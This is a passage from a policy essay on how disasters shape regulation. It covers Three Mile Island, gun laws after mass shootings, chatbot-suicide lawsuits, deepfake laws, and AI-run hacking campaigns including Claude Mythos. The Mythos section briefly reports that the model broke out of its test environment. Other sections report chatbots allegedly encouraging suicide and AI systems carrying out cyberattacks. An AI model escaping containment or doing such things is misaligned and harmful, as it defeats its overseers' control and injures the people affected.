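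Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, independently reached a similar result and also estimated what constituents wanted. They studied 666 House votes from 2005 to 2018, counting terrorist attacks, mass shootings and industrial accidents as distractions along with natural disasters. About $11,000 more from groups that opposed the constituents' position was associated with an increase in the chance that a member would vote against the constituents of 8.3 percentage points in normal times and 20.8 points when a major shock dominated the news. The researchers inferred constituents' views from residents who gave money to political campaigns, so their measure may represent less active voters poorly. It did match surveys and Californian referendums fairly well.

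Balles and colleagues also found that when control of the government was split between parties, the majority party's leaders sometimes used these distractions to bring forward controversial bills. Kaplan and colleagues had found no such scheduling. Presidents seem to do something similar. Djourelova and Durante (2021), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, found that over four decades presidents were more likely to sign executive orders just before busy news days, but only under divided government, when Congress was more likely to criticise them.

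## Three Mile Island and US mass shootings: vivid events and domestic law

An AI safety law needs a majority in a legislature and imposes costs on a domestic industry that can pay lobbyists to oppose it. Two American cases resemble that situation more closely than decisions about foreign crises do. In 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and within two years the government had imposed many new safety requirements on nuclear plants. Mass shootings lead state legislators to introduce more gun bills, but where Republicans control the legislature, the laws passed afterward tend to loosen gun restrictions.

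### Policy windows and ready proposals

John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", wanted to know why Congress takes up some ideas and ignores others. In the late 1970s he interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three things develop more or less separately: the problems that worry officials, the proposals specialists are working on, and the political situation, which includes elections, the public mood and organised interests.

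A **policy window** is a short period in which advocates can bring the three together. One can open when a disaster makes a problem urgent or an election puts new people in office. Advocates then put forward proposals they have often been promoting for years, because there is rarely time to develop new ones. The window closes when legislators feel they have dealt with the problem, fail to agree or turn to something else. It can also close because nobody had an acceptable proposal ready. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress had drafts to work from because it had been arguing over oil-spill liability since the mid-1970s.

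Kingdon's account is hard to test, since anyone can identify a policy window after a law has passed. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is more informative because it compares several kinds of disaster. In his profile for the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland wrote that most disasters drew more attention to the problem when they did more damage and received more coverage, but that what happened next varied with the politics of each field.

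| Kind of disaster | Who had organised beforehand | What usually followed |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Scientists and engineers who largely agreed on what to do | Debate about prevention, such as stronger buildings |
| Hurricanes | No comparable group | Debate mostly about relief for victims |
| Oil spills | Environmental groups and the oil industry, on opposite sides | Pressure on an industry that found it hard to defend polluted beaches |
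| Nuclear accidents | Antinuclear groups and the nuclear industry, on opposite sides | A dispute over what the accident had proved |

Birkland's conclusion about nuclear power depends almost entirely on Three Mile Island, the only major accident at an American commercial plant. Nuclear power is still the closest of the four cases to AI, because in both, critics and companies have organised and most of the possible harm is hard to photograph.

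### The accident and the warning before it

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island failed. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, although the instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. As the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency water supply, and the core overheated. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.)

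*The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown at a nuclear plant, opened twelve days before the accident. For five days, officials who did not know the state of the reactor debated whether to evacuate the area. About half the core had melted. According to Walker's history *Three Mile Island* (2004), officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known this.

Three Mile Island was close to a pure warning shot because it did very little harm to health. The roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. A team from three federal agencies predicted about one additional cancer death. In 1997 researchers at the University of North Carolina argued that the radiation had increased lung cancer and leukaemia. But a University of Pittsburgh team that followed 32,135 nearby residents until 1998 found close to the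 expected number of cancers.

In 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar sequence of events began at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but an operator stopped the leak in time. That year an engineer named Carlyle Michelson drafted a report explaining how the water-level readings could mislead operators during such a leak. Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed the Three Mile Island reactor, and the NRC both received drafts, but neither followed up. Specialists had much of the information before the public crisis, and it changed very little. This shows that a near miss can be easy to ignore when only insiders know about it, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publicity, because a melted core is also much stronger evidence of danger than a leak that an operator stopped.

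### Who made the new rules

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and gave it six months. Its report, published at the end of October 1979, blamed people more than equipment. It found that operators were poorly trained, managers had not passed on safety information, and the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience first. The commission made 44 recommendations. A proposal to halt new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commissioners.

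Carter's staff endorsed 38 of the recommendations. They opposed the most controversial one, which was to replace the NRC with an agency under a single administrator, partly because key members of Congress did not support it. Carter instead appointed a new chairman and asked Congress to strengthen the chairman's powers.

The NRC had already suspended new licences while it worked out what to change. It required better instruments, closer radiation monitoring and stricter licensing for senior operators, and it put more inspectors at the plants. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, it issued a rule that no new plant could receive an operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan. The rule was binding and applied to an organised industry.

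The NRC could move that quickly because Congress had long since given the regulator power to write safety rules and refuse licences, so it did not need a new majority in Congress for every change. Some of the work was also ready. The NRC told local governments to plan for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of a plant and for contaminated food within about fifty. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended those distances in December 1978, three months before the accident.

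Congress was much more cautious when members had to vote on stopping construction. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, recorded two attempts to impose a six-month moratorium on construction permits. The Senate rejected the first in July by 57 votes to 34 (*Nuclear Power*, 1979), and the House rejected the second after the Kemeny report by 254 to 135 (*Nuclear Construction Moratorium*, 1979). The House vote was partly symbolic, since the NRC had already paused licensing. But it suggests that even after a harsh official report, most members would not support a measure that directly threatened the industry's growth.

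A less threatening bill passed easily. The House approved the NRC's budget bill by 386 to 9 on 10 June 1980, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The resulting law raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation. The old limits had embarrassed the NRC, which had fined the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, $155,000 for violations that would have brought $725,000 in fines without them. Higher fines and better emergency planning left the industry free to keep building, so the industry's supporters could vote for them.

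No US federal agency has a mandate to write safety rules for frontier AI developers and enforce them by withholding licences, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for nuclear plants. People who hope for a "Three Mile Island for AI" therefore cannot assume that an AI accident would lead to binding rules as quickly as Three Mile Island did.

### The industry polices itself

The utilities also created their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million a year. Its staff set standards, inspected and rated plants, and shamed executives whose plants performed badly, a practice one scholar called "management by embarrassment".

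The utilities cooperated because another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them, and because they wanted to limit the government's role in how they managed their plants. INPO was voluntary, but it worked alongside the NRC, which could close a reactor. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators routinely slept on duty. INPO then successfully pressed the utility's board to replace its chief executive.

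Several measures of safety improved across the industry after the mid-1980s, including the number of automatic shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. Walker credited much of the improvement to the reforms after the accident. INPO's contribution is hard to separate from the NRC's because every plant dealt with both.

### Reactor orders were already collapsing

Orders for new reactors in the United States fell sharply before the accident, so the dates don't support the common belief that the accident, or the rules that followed it, ended the growth of nuclear power there. Utilities ordered a record 44 reactors in 1973, but only 11 from 1975 to 1978. They then ordered none for about three decades, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978.

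In a blog post on the reasons for the industry's decline, Koomey and Hultman (2011) calculated that about 40 percent of all the cancellations came before 1979. They pointed to several causes that had nothing to do with the accident:

- Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s. By the end of the decade growth had slowed to about 3 percent.
- Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand. From 1975 to 1984 they had between 30 and 41 percent.
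- Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which made it very expensive to borrow for a project that took years to build.
- Costs also rose sharply in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

The new requirements after the accident raised costs and delayed some reactors that utilities were already building, and many Americans who had been ambivalent about new plants turned against them. About 60 percent of the cancellations came in 1979 or later, so the accident may have contributed to many of them. Koomey and Hultman acknowledged that nobody can divide the blame exactly. But the accident can't have caused a fall in orders that was nearly complete when it happened. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, warned against making the same mistake about the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, because the industry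 was already in economic trouble worldwide.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

Three Mile Island is a single case, but mass shootings are frequent enough to study statistically, and fifty state legislatures can respond to them. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) studies these responses. According to Poliquin, its data cover more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws between 1990 and 2014.

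The researchers counted shootings in which at least four people other than the gunman died, excluding gang and drug violence. They compared a state's lawmaking in the year after a shooting with its lawmaking in other years and with other states' lawmaking at the time. This accounted for lasting differences between states and for national changes in gun politics. The method assumes that, after these adjustments, the timing of a shooting is unrelated to what the legislature was already going to do, which seems reasonable.

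| In the year after a mass shooting | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | 15 percent more |
| Laws loosening gun rules, under Republican-controlled legislatures | About twice as many |
| Gun laws enacted, under Democratic-controlled legislatures | No statistically significant change |

Legislators responded to more than the number of deaths. Mass shootings account for well under 1 percent of American gun deaths, but each mass shooting death led to about 80 times as many new bills as an ordinary gun homicide. The effect grew with media coverage.

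However, legislatures enacted fewer than one in six of the bills over the whole period. An average state considered about 16 firearm bills a year, so a 15 percent increase means two or three more. If those passed at the usual rate, they would add less than half a law.

The estimates for laws are less certain than the estimate for bills because there are far fewer laws to count. An earlier version of the study put the increase in loosening laws at 75 percent. Shootings may also sometimes lead to tighter gun laws, even though the study found no significant effect in Democratic legislatures. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and New York passed a strict gun law about a month later. A comparison of states with and without shootings would count New York as unaffected, so it can miss the influence of a massacre that shocks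 the whole country.

### How one event can support opposite laws

Supporters of gun control see a mass shooting as evidence that dangerous people can get guns too easily, while opponents often see it as evidence that the victims needed guns to defend themselves. In 1991 a man killed 23 people in a cafeteria in Killeen, Texas. Suzanna Hupp, whose parents died there, had left her revolver in her car because state law did not let her carry it. She became a leading campaigner for the right to carry concealed weapons. In 1993 Governor Ann Richards, a Democrat, vetoed a bill to hold a referendum on concealed carry. George W. Bush defeated her the next year and signed a concealed-carry law in 1995.

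The campaign gained a powerful witness from the shooting and, after the election, a governor who would sign the bill. In Kingdon's terms, opponents of regulation can also use a policy window if they have a proposal ready. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, a company could likewise argue that defenders need faster access to powerful models and fewer restrictions on using them.

Public opinion doesn't determine whether laws change either. After Uvalde, Poliquin noted that national polls showed majority support for banning assault weapons, but none of the 30 states with Republican-controlled legislatures had such a ban. Senators from those states had little reason to defy their voters. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said stricter gun laws could not have prevented the attack.

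Vivid events increase the number of bills introduced more than the number of laws passed because a single legislator can introduce a bill within days and show constituents that someone is acting, even if it has no chance of passing. To become law, a bill usually has to get through committees and two chambers and then be signed by the governor, and organised opponents can block it at any of these stages. The number of AI bills that members of Congress introduced in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how many will become law.

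Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act a month after the Uvalde shooting, with votes from fifteen Republican senators. The law added checks on gun buyers under 21 and funded mental health services and state crisis programmes, but it did not ban any weapons. As with nuclear power in 1980, a shocking event helped to pass measures that many of the usual opponents could accept, but not the one they most disliked.

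Supporters of gun control have also become better organised. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that whenever the issue makes news, he now expects well-informed advocates "ready to promote specific policies", which earlier campaigners could not do as well. Opponents have organised too, and by then more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions. Supporters of a law may therefore have to keep fighting for it after it passes.

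## Chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes: AI harms with named victims

Few AI failures have victims whom a television audience would recognise. The clearest examples of such victims are teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and women and girls whose photographs other people turned into sexual images. By December 2026 both harms had led to binding rules, most of which covered little beyond the specific harms people had seen. Legislators had usually begun drafting before the best-known coverage appeared, and some AI harms with equally identifiable victims produced no new law.

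### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility.

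Federal officials responded with two inquiries within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested their chatbots' effects on children. The FTC issued the order as part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Five days later Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The lawsuit was not the only reason for these inquiries. In mid-August Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley, who later chaired the hearing, began investigating Meta the next day, before the Raines sued.

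The companies also changed their products. OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers in September, which Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* described as part of a possible attempt to ward off federal regulation. Character.AI went further by ending open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. No American law required the change, and the company could reverse it without penalty, but the lawsuits gave it a strong financial reason to keep it.

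### What California passed and what it vetoed

On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots. Bellan (2025) reported in *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* that the bill gained momentum after Adam Raine's death. But state senators had introduced it more than two months before he died, on 30 January according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* records that the state Senate passed it by 28 votes to 4. The vote took place in June, when few people outside the family knew of his death.

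Sewell Setzer's death is a better candidate for the bill's origin. Garcia's lawsuit came three months before the bill, and she campaigned for it. The Raines' case probably helped at the end, when the Assembly and the governor still had to agree. It did not preserve the bill's stronger provisions. An official analysis by the California Legislature lists what late amendments changed:

| Provision | Earlier version | After the amendments |
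|---|---|---|
| Checks on the company | Audits by a third party | The company reports on itself |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Required generally | Required only where users would otherwise be misled |
| Reminder every three hours | For all users | Only for users the company knows to be minors |
| Smart speakers and video games | Covered | Exempt |

Some child-safety groups withdrew their support, saying the bill had conceded too much to the industry. CalMatters (2025) reports that two of them, Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, instead backed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harming them, for example by encouraging self-harm. The legislature passed both bills, but Newsom vetoed AB 1064, arguing that it might amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

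SB 243 is still binding. Since 1 January 2026 companies have had to maintain and publish a protocol for keeping suicidal content from users, and to limit sexually explicit content for users they know are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027 companies must also report each year to the state's suicide-prevention office. These duties closely match the complaints in the two lawsuits. The law does not cover other harms, such as false medical advice.

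### Many bills, and little from Congress

Other states soon took up the subject. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures that year. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, September 2026) reported that technology companies were pushing for bill wording that would exempt some of their main products. It also featured Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

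The wording of these bills can matter more than the number that pass. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared similar bills in several states. Arizona's protections for children applied only to minors with accounts, so a child using a chatbot without one would not have been covered. Advocates also worried about bills that relied on state attorneys general to enforce them, because many of those offices are short of money.

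In Congress, senators from both parties kept introducing bills. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors in October 2025. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes the CHATBOT Act, a bill from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would make companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use. Two more bipartisan bills followed in June and July. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, almost fifteen months after the parents testified.

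Legislation faced obstacles besides industry lobbying. Courts had struck down earlier state laws on children's internet use on free-speech grounds. Mullin (2026) objected to the Cruz and Schatz bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Some child-safety advocates preferred no federal law to a weak one. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that a "mediocre or weak" law that overrode state laws was a nonstarter.

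The age of the victims seems to have influenced the proposals. Most of these bills protect minors, although adults have died too. In early 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his adult son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggested that rulings in such lawsuits could set standards before Congress acted. Legislators found it easier to agree on protecting children, although the privacy group EPIC had published a model law, the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, that would protect all users.

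### The schoolgirls and the pop star

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and her friends and shared them on Snapchat. The same month, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey, including Francesca Mani, discovered that boys had done this to them. Three months later anonymous users posted sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift on X, and one post got about 47 million views before X removed it.

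The Swift images received the most publicity but did not have the greatest effect. The White House called them alarming, and within a week senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, so the Senate had to pass it again in January 2026, two years after the images spread.

The law that passed was more closely tied to the school cases. Elliston's mother had spent months trying to get the pictures taken down, and Snapchat removed them only after Senator Cruz's office intervened. In June 2024 Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

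A House member had already introduced a bill against sexual deepfakes in May 2023, before either school case. The House approved the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, a year and a half after the school cases, when coverage was past its height. President Trump signed it on 19 May. By then the girls had been campaigning for many months, and the first lady, Melania Trump, had taken up the bill. The girls' persistence and her support explain the timing better than a surge of news does.

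Large platforms such as Meta and Snap supported the law, which required little change from them because their own rules already prohibited these images. The law binds platforms, but it places no duty on a company that only builds an image generator. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, when the removal duty took effect. The NO FAKES Act would go further by giving everyone a federal right over AI copies of their voice and likeness, with platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work. That bill was still before a Senate committee in mid-June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026).

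### The Grok images

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Some victims spoke to reporters, but most were anonymous, and the public knew the scandal more for its scale and the company responsible than for any one person's story.

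Regulators used existing powers almost at once. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. X first limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users. On 15 January Ofcom (2026) noted that X had said it was now preventing the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. X had therefore largely responded to the practice that caused the scandal before any regulator reached a decision or any legislature passed a law.

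In 2025, the British Parliament made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, but ministers did not immediately bring the offence into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* explains that the Grok controversy prompted them to do so in February 2026. The publicity clearly sped up a decision that the government had already made in principle.

The British ban on "nudification" tools has a similar history. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) traced it to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls, published shortly before the scandal, and to an amendment by a Conservative peer, Baroness Bertin. The ban became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The Act criminalises making or supplying such tools, so it covers developers as well as the people who share the pictures.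 Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* adds that the Act creates a 48-hour removal duty, with personal criminal liability for failing to comply.

The EU offers stronger evidence that the scandal changed the content of a law. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, to reduce the burden on companies, and the proposal contained no ban on nudification. The European Parliament added one to its negotiating position in March 2026. The final law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but exempts systems with adequate safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives the maximum penalty as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's annual turnover. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal.

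The same law loosened other parts of the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Images of real women and girls had led to a strict rule about such images but had not stopped the wider loosening of the Act. They may have made that loosening easier to vote for, though nobody can show this from the vote alone.

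Enforcement was much slower than the initial response. By mid-October Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content and had still made no findings (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The Commission's case was still open in early December. Vergnolle argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that existing EU law should have prevented the scandal. That law required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. If Vergnolle is right, a new ban will do little unless regulators are willing to enforce it.

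Minnesota went further than Congress and banned nudification technology itself. Legislators had been working on the bill since 2025, after a group of women in the state learned that a male friend had used AI to make sexual images of them. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026) condemned Grok's images but thought the law was far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Evidently, a law with a narrow purpose can be carelessly drafted even when legislators do not rush.

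### Victims without a law

Other AI harms with publicly identified victims have had no comparable result. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police released video from the car, and the governor suspended Uber's tests in the state about a week after her death. But Congress passed no safety law for self-driving cars. A bill it had already been considering, which would have let companies put more of them on the road, died at the end of the year. The crash may have hurt the bill's chances, although several senators had opposed it beforehand.

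In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Members of Congress introduced bills to restrict the technology, but none passed. Williams sued, and in 2024 he won a settlement that limits how Detroit's police can use the technology but doesn't apply to other departments.

These cases suggest that how much companies and governments would lose from a remedy matters as much as sympathy for the victim. Almost nobody publicly defends making sexual images of schoolgirls, and large companies would lose little by giving up that business. But an industry and several state governments supported self-driving cars, and police forces wanted to keep facial recognition. Robinson found the same pattern in foreign policy. However, such explanations are easy to find after the fact, and there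 are too few cases here to establish a rule.

A binding rule on AI can also pass without named victims. Two weeks before signing SB 243, Newsom signed SB 53, a California law on frontier developers that no comparable victim had prompted. The other laws are also narrow for reasons other than how the harm became known. American legislators have to worry about free-speech challenges, and companies fight hardest against duties that apply to all their products. Newsom's two decisions on 13 October 2025 are the best evidence for this. The same deaths had made both chatbot bills urgent, and he signed only the one that required less of the companies.

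## AI-run hacks and Claude Mythos, November 2025 to June 2026

The victims of AI-assisted hacking are harder to picture than those of chatbots and deepfakes. They may not know that someone copied their tax records, let alone that an AI system helped. Between November 2025 and July 2026, companies reported three serious hacking campaigns in which AI systems did most of the work. Officials responded with a congressional hearing, a few letters and some denials.

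In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it was withholding a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was too good at hacking. No disaster had occurred, but within ten weeks the US government had ordered a voluntary testing scheme for new models and then used export-control law to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

### Three attacks and one hearing

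In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude that September to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Several attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), made front pages.

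Officials responded to this incident with somewhat more than the "sleepy congressional hearing" described in *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the essay that counted nearly all such incidents as ignored. Within two weeks, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). On 2 December, Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, sent the National Cyber Director six questions, including when Anthropic had told the government about the attack. At the 17 December hearing, the head of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities appeared in Amodei's place.

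The essay was right that members asked little of AI companies at the hearing. The transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows that the hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services. Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, said the subject was "not about slowing innovation". Members wanted to renew an expiring law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. Democrats also complained about staff cuts at the government's cyber-defence agency and about sales of advanced chips to China. In the opening statements, only Delia Ramirez called for AI developers to limit how people use their products, and she was mainly objecting to government surveillance.

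Most members treated the campaign as a China issue. In its invitation to Anthropic, the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that the attackers had succeeded "even when providers maintain strong safeguards" (quoted in the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Seen this way, Anthropic was an unlikely target for new rules because it had caught the hackers and reported them.

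The breaches in Mexico did more obvious harm. Over the winter of 2025–26 a hacker used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into government agencies, including the federal tax authority. An Israeli startup, Gambit Security, disclosed the breaches on 25 February, the same day it announced $61 million in funding. It said the hacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Its full report came out on 10 April, three days after the Mythos announcement. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises it.

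Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts involved. In Mexico, the electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems, and the national digital agency would not comment on the breaches, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Such denials make it hard for officials to call for a law to prevent further breaches.

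Two Mexican bills came before Gambit's public disclosure, so coverage of its findings did not prompt them. A cybersecurity bill appears in the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2026) of 7 January, and Ruiz (2026), a senator from the governing party, proposed a national AI law on 11 February.

JadePuffer, an extortion attack on a database, received the least attention. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, reported that the security company Sysdig considered it the first ransomware operation an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.) Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, replied that a human still directed the AI, and did so without much skill. The attacker had kept no means of unlocking the data and had given no address for the ransom. Few people outside the security industry noticed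 the report, and according to the essay it produced little or no policy reaction.

"Ignored" is too strong for the espionage campaign, about right for JadePuffer, and only partly right for Mexico, where officials had reasons to keep quiet. According to the essay, an incident needs an authoritative source to say that it matters, which is why OpenAI's own disclosure of a breach in July drew more notice. But Anthropic's report on the Chinese hackers also came from such a source and led only to an inquiry, so an authoritative source may draw attention to an incident without bringing about a new rule.

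### Who knew about Mythos, and when

On 7 April Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in a system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that similar abilities would soon spread to people who might misuse them. The company therefore gave the model to large technology firms, a bank and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first.

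Senior officials had already heard about the model. Fortune (2026) cited reporting that Anthropic had warned the government at least a month earlier. Nine days before the announcement, after Fortune had obtained a draft of it, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described those private warnings. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) covered the two high-level meetings in the table.

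| Date in 2026 | What officials heard or did | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| By about 10 March | Anthropic warned officials that a new model made cyberattacks more likely | Little or nothing |
| Late March | The warnings continued | Fortune reported on the model, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell |
| About 31 March | Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about security | The press reported the call on 10 April |
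| 7 April | Bessent and Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of large banks | Anthropic announced Mythos; the press reported the bank meeting two days later |
| Late April | The White House cyber office met technology companies and trade groups | The press reported the meetings on 4 May |
| 2 June | President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing | The order was public |

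The date of Vance's call is uncertain. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts it in April and adds Elon Musk to the participants, so there may have been two calls. It also reports that Vance, who had championed deregulation, grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

The warnings came before the coverage, which suggests that officials were responding mainly to what Anthropic told them. The bank meeting supports this, because it took place on the day of the announcement and officials had sent the invitations before most of the coverage appeared. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the meeting was meant to make sure the bankers knew the risks. News of the meeting then made the danger look more serious. Livingston found a similar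 pattern in humanitarian crises, where official action often triggered the coverage.

However, Anthropic's first warnings produced no visible response for about three weeks. The known meetings came only after the March leak, and close to an announcement that officials knew was coming. A treasury secretary who expects widespread news reports that an AI model can break into banks has a good reason to talk to the banks first. Even if the briefings gave officials their reason to act, the prospect of publicity may have hurried them, which would be a small accelerant effect.

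Banks, power plants and secret government networks were also at risk, and governments protect these whether or not the threats to them are televised. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, wrote that officials became interested in restrictions after major companies with early access warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Anthropic's technical report on Mythos had also described the model breaking out of its test environment, but that passage, deep in a 244-page document, drew little attention.

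### From a drug-style licence to a voluntary test

The Trump administration had seemed settled on its AI policy. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, and a few weeks later Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Robinson's model predicts that a government with a settled policy will keep it and defend it, but the administration began to reconsider within weeks, even though it had no disaster to explain.

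The Trump administration may have been less decided than it looked. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that economic and technology advisers worried about slowing the industry, while security officials feared a major AI-assisted attack. One of its sources said that work on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before government agencies used them had begun before Mythos. Many of the other ideas under discussion had appeared in Biden's order. Mythos thus strengthened people who already had proposals, much as the Racak massacre had strengthened Albright.

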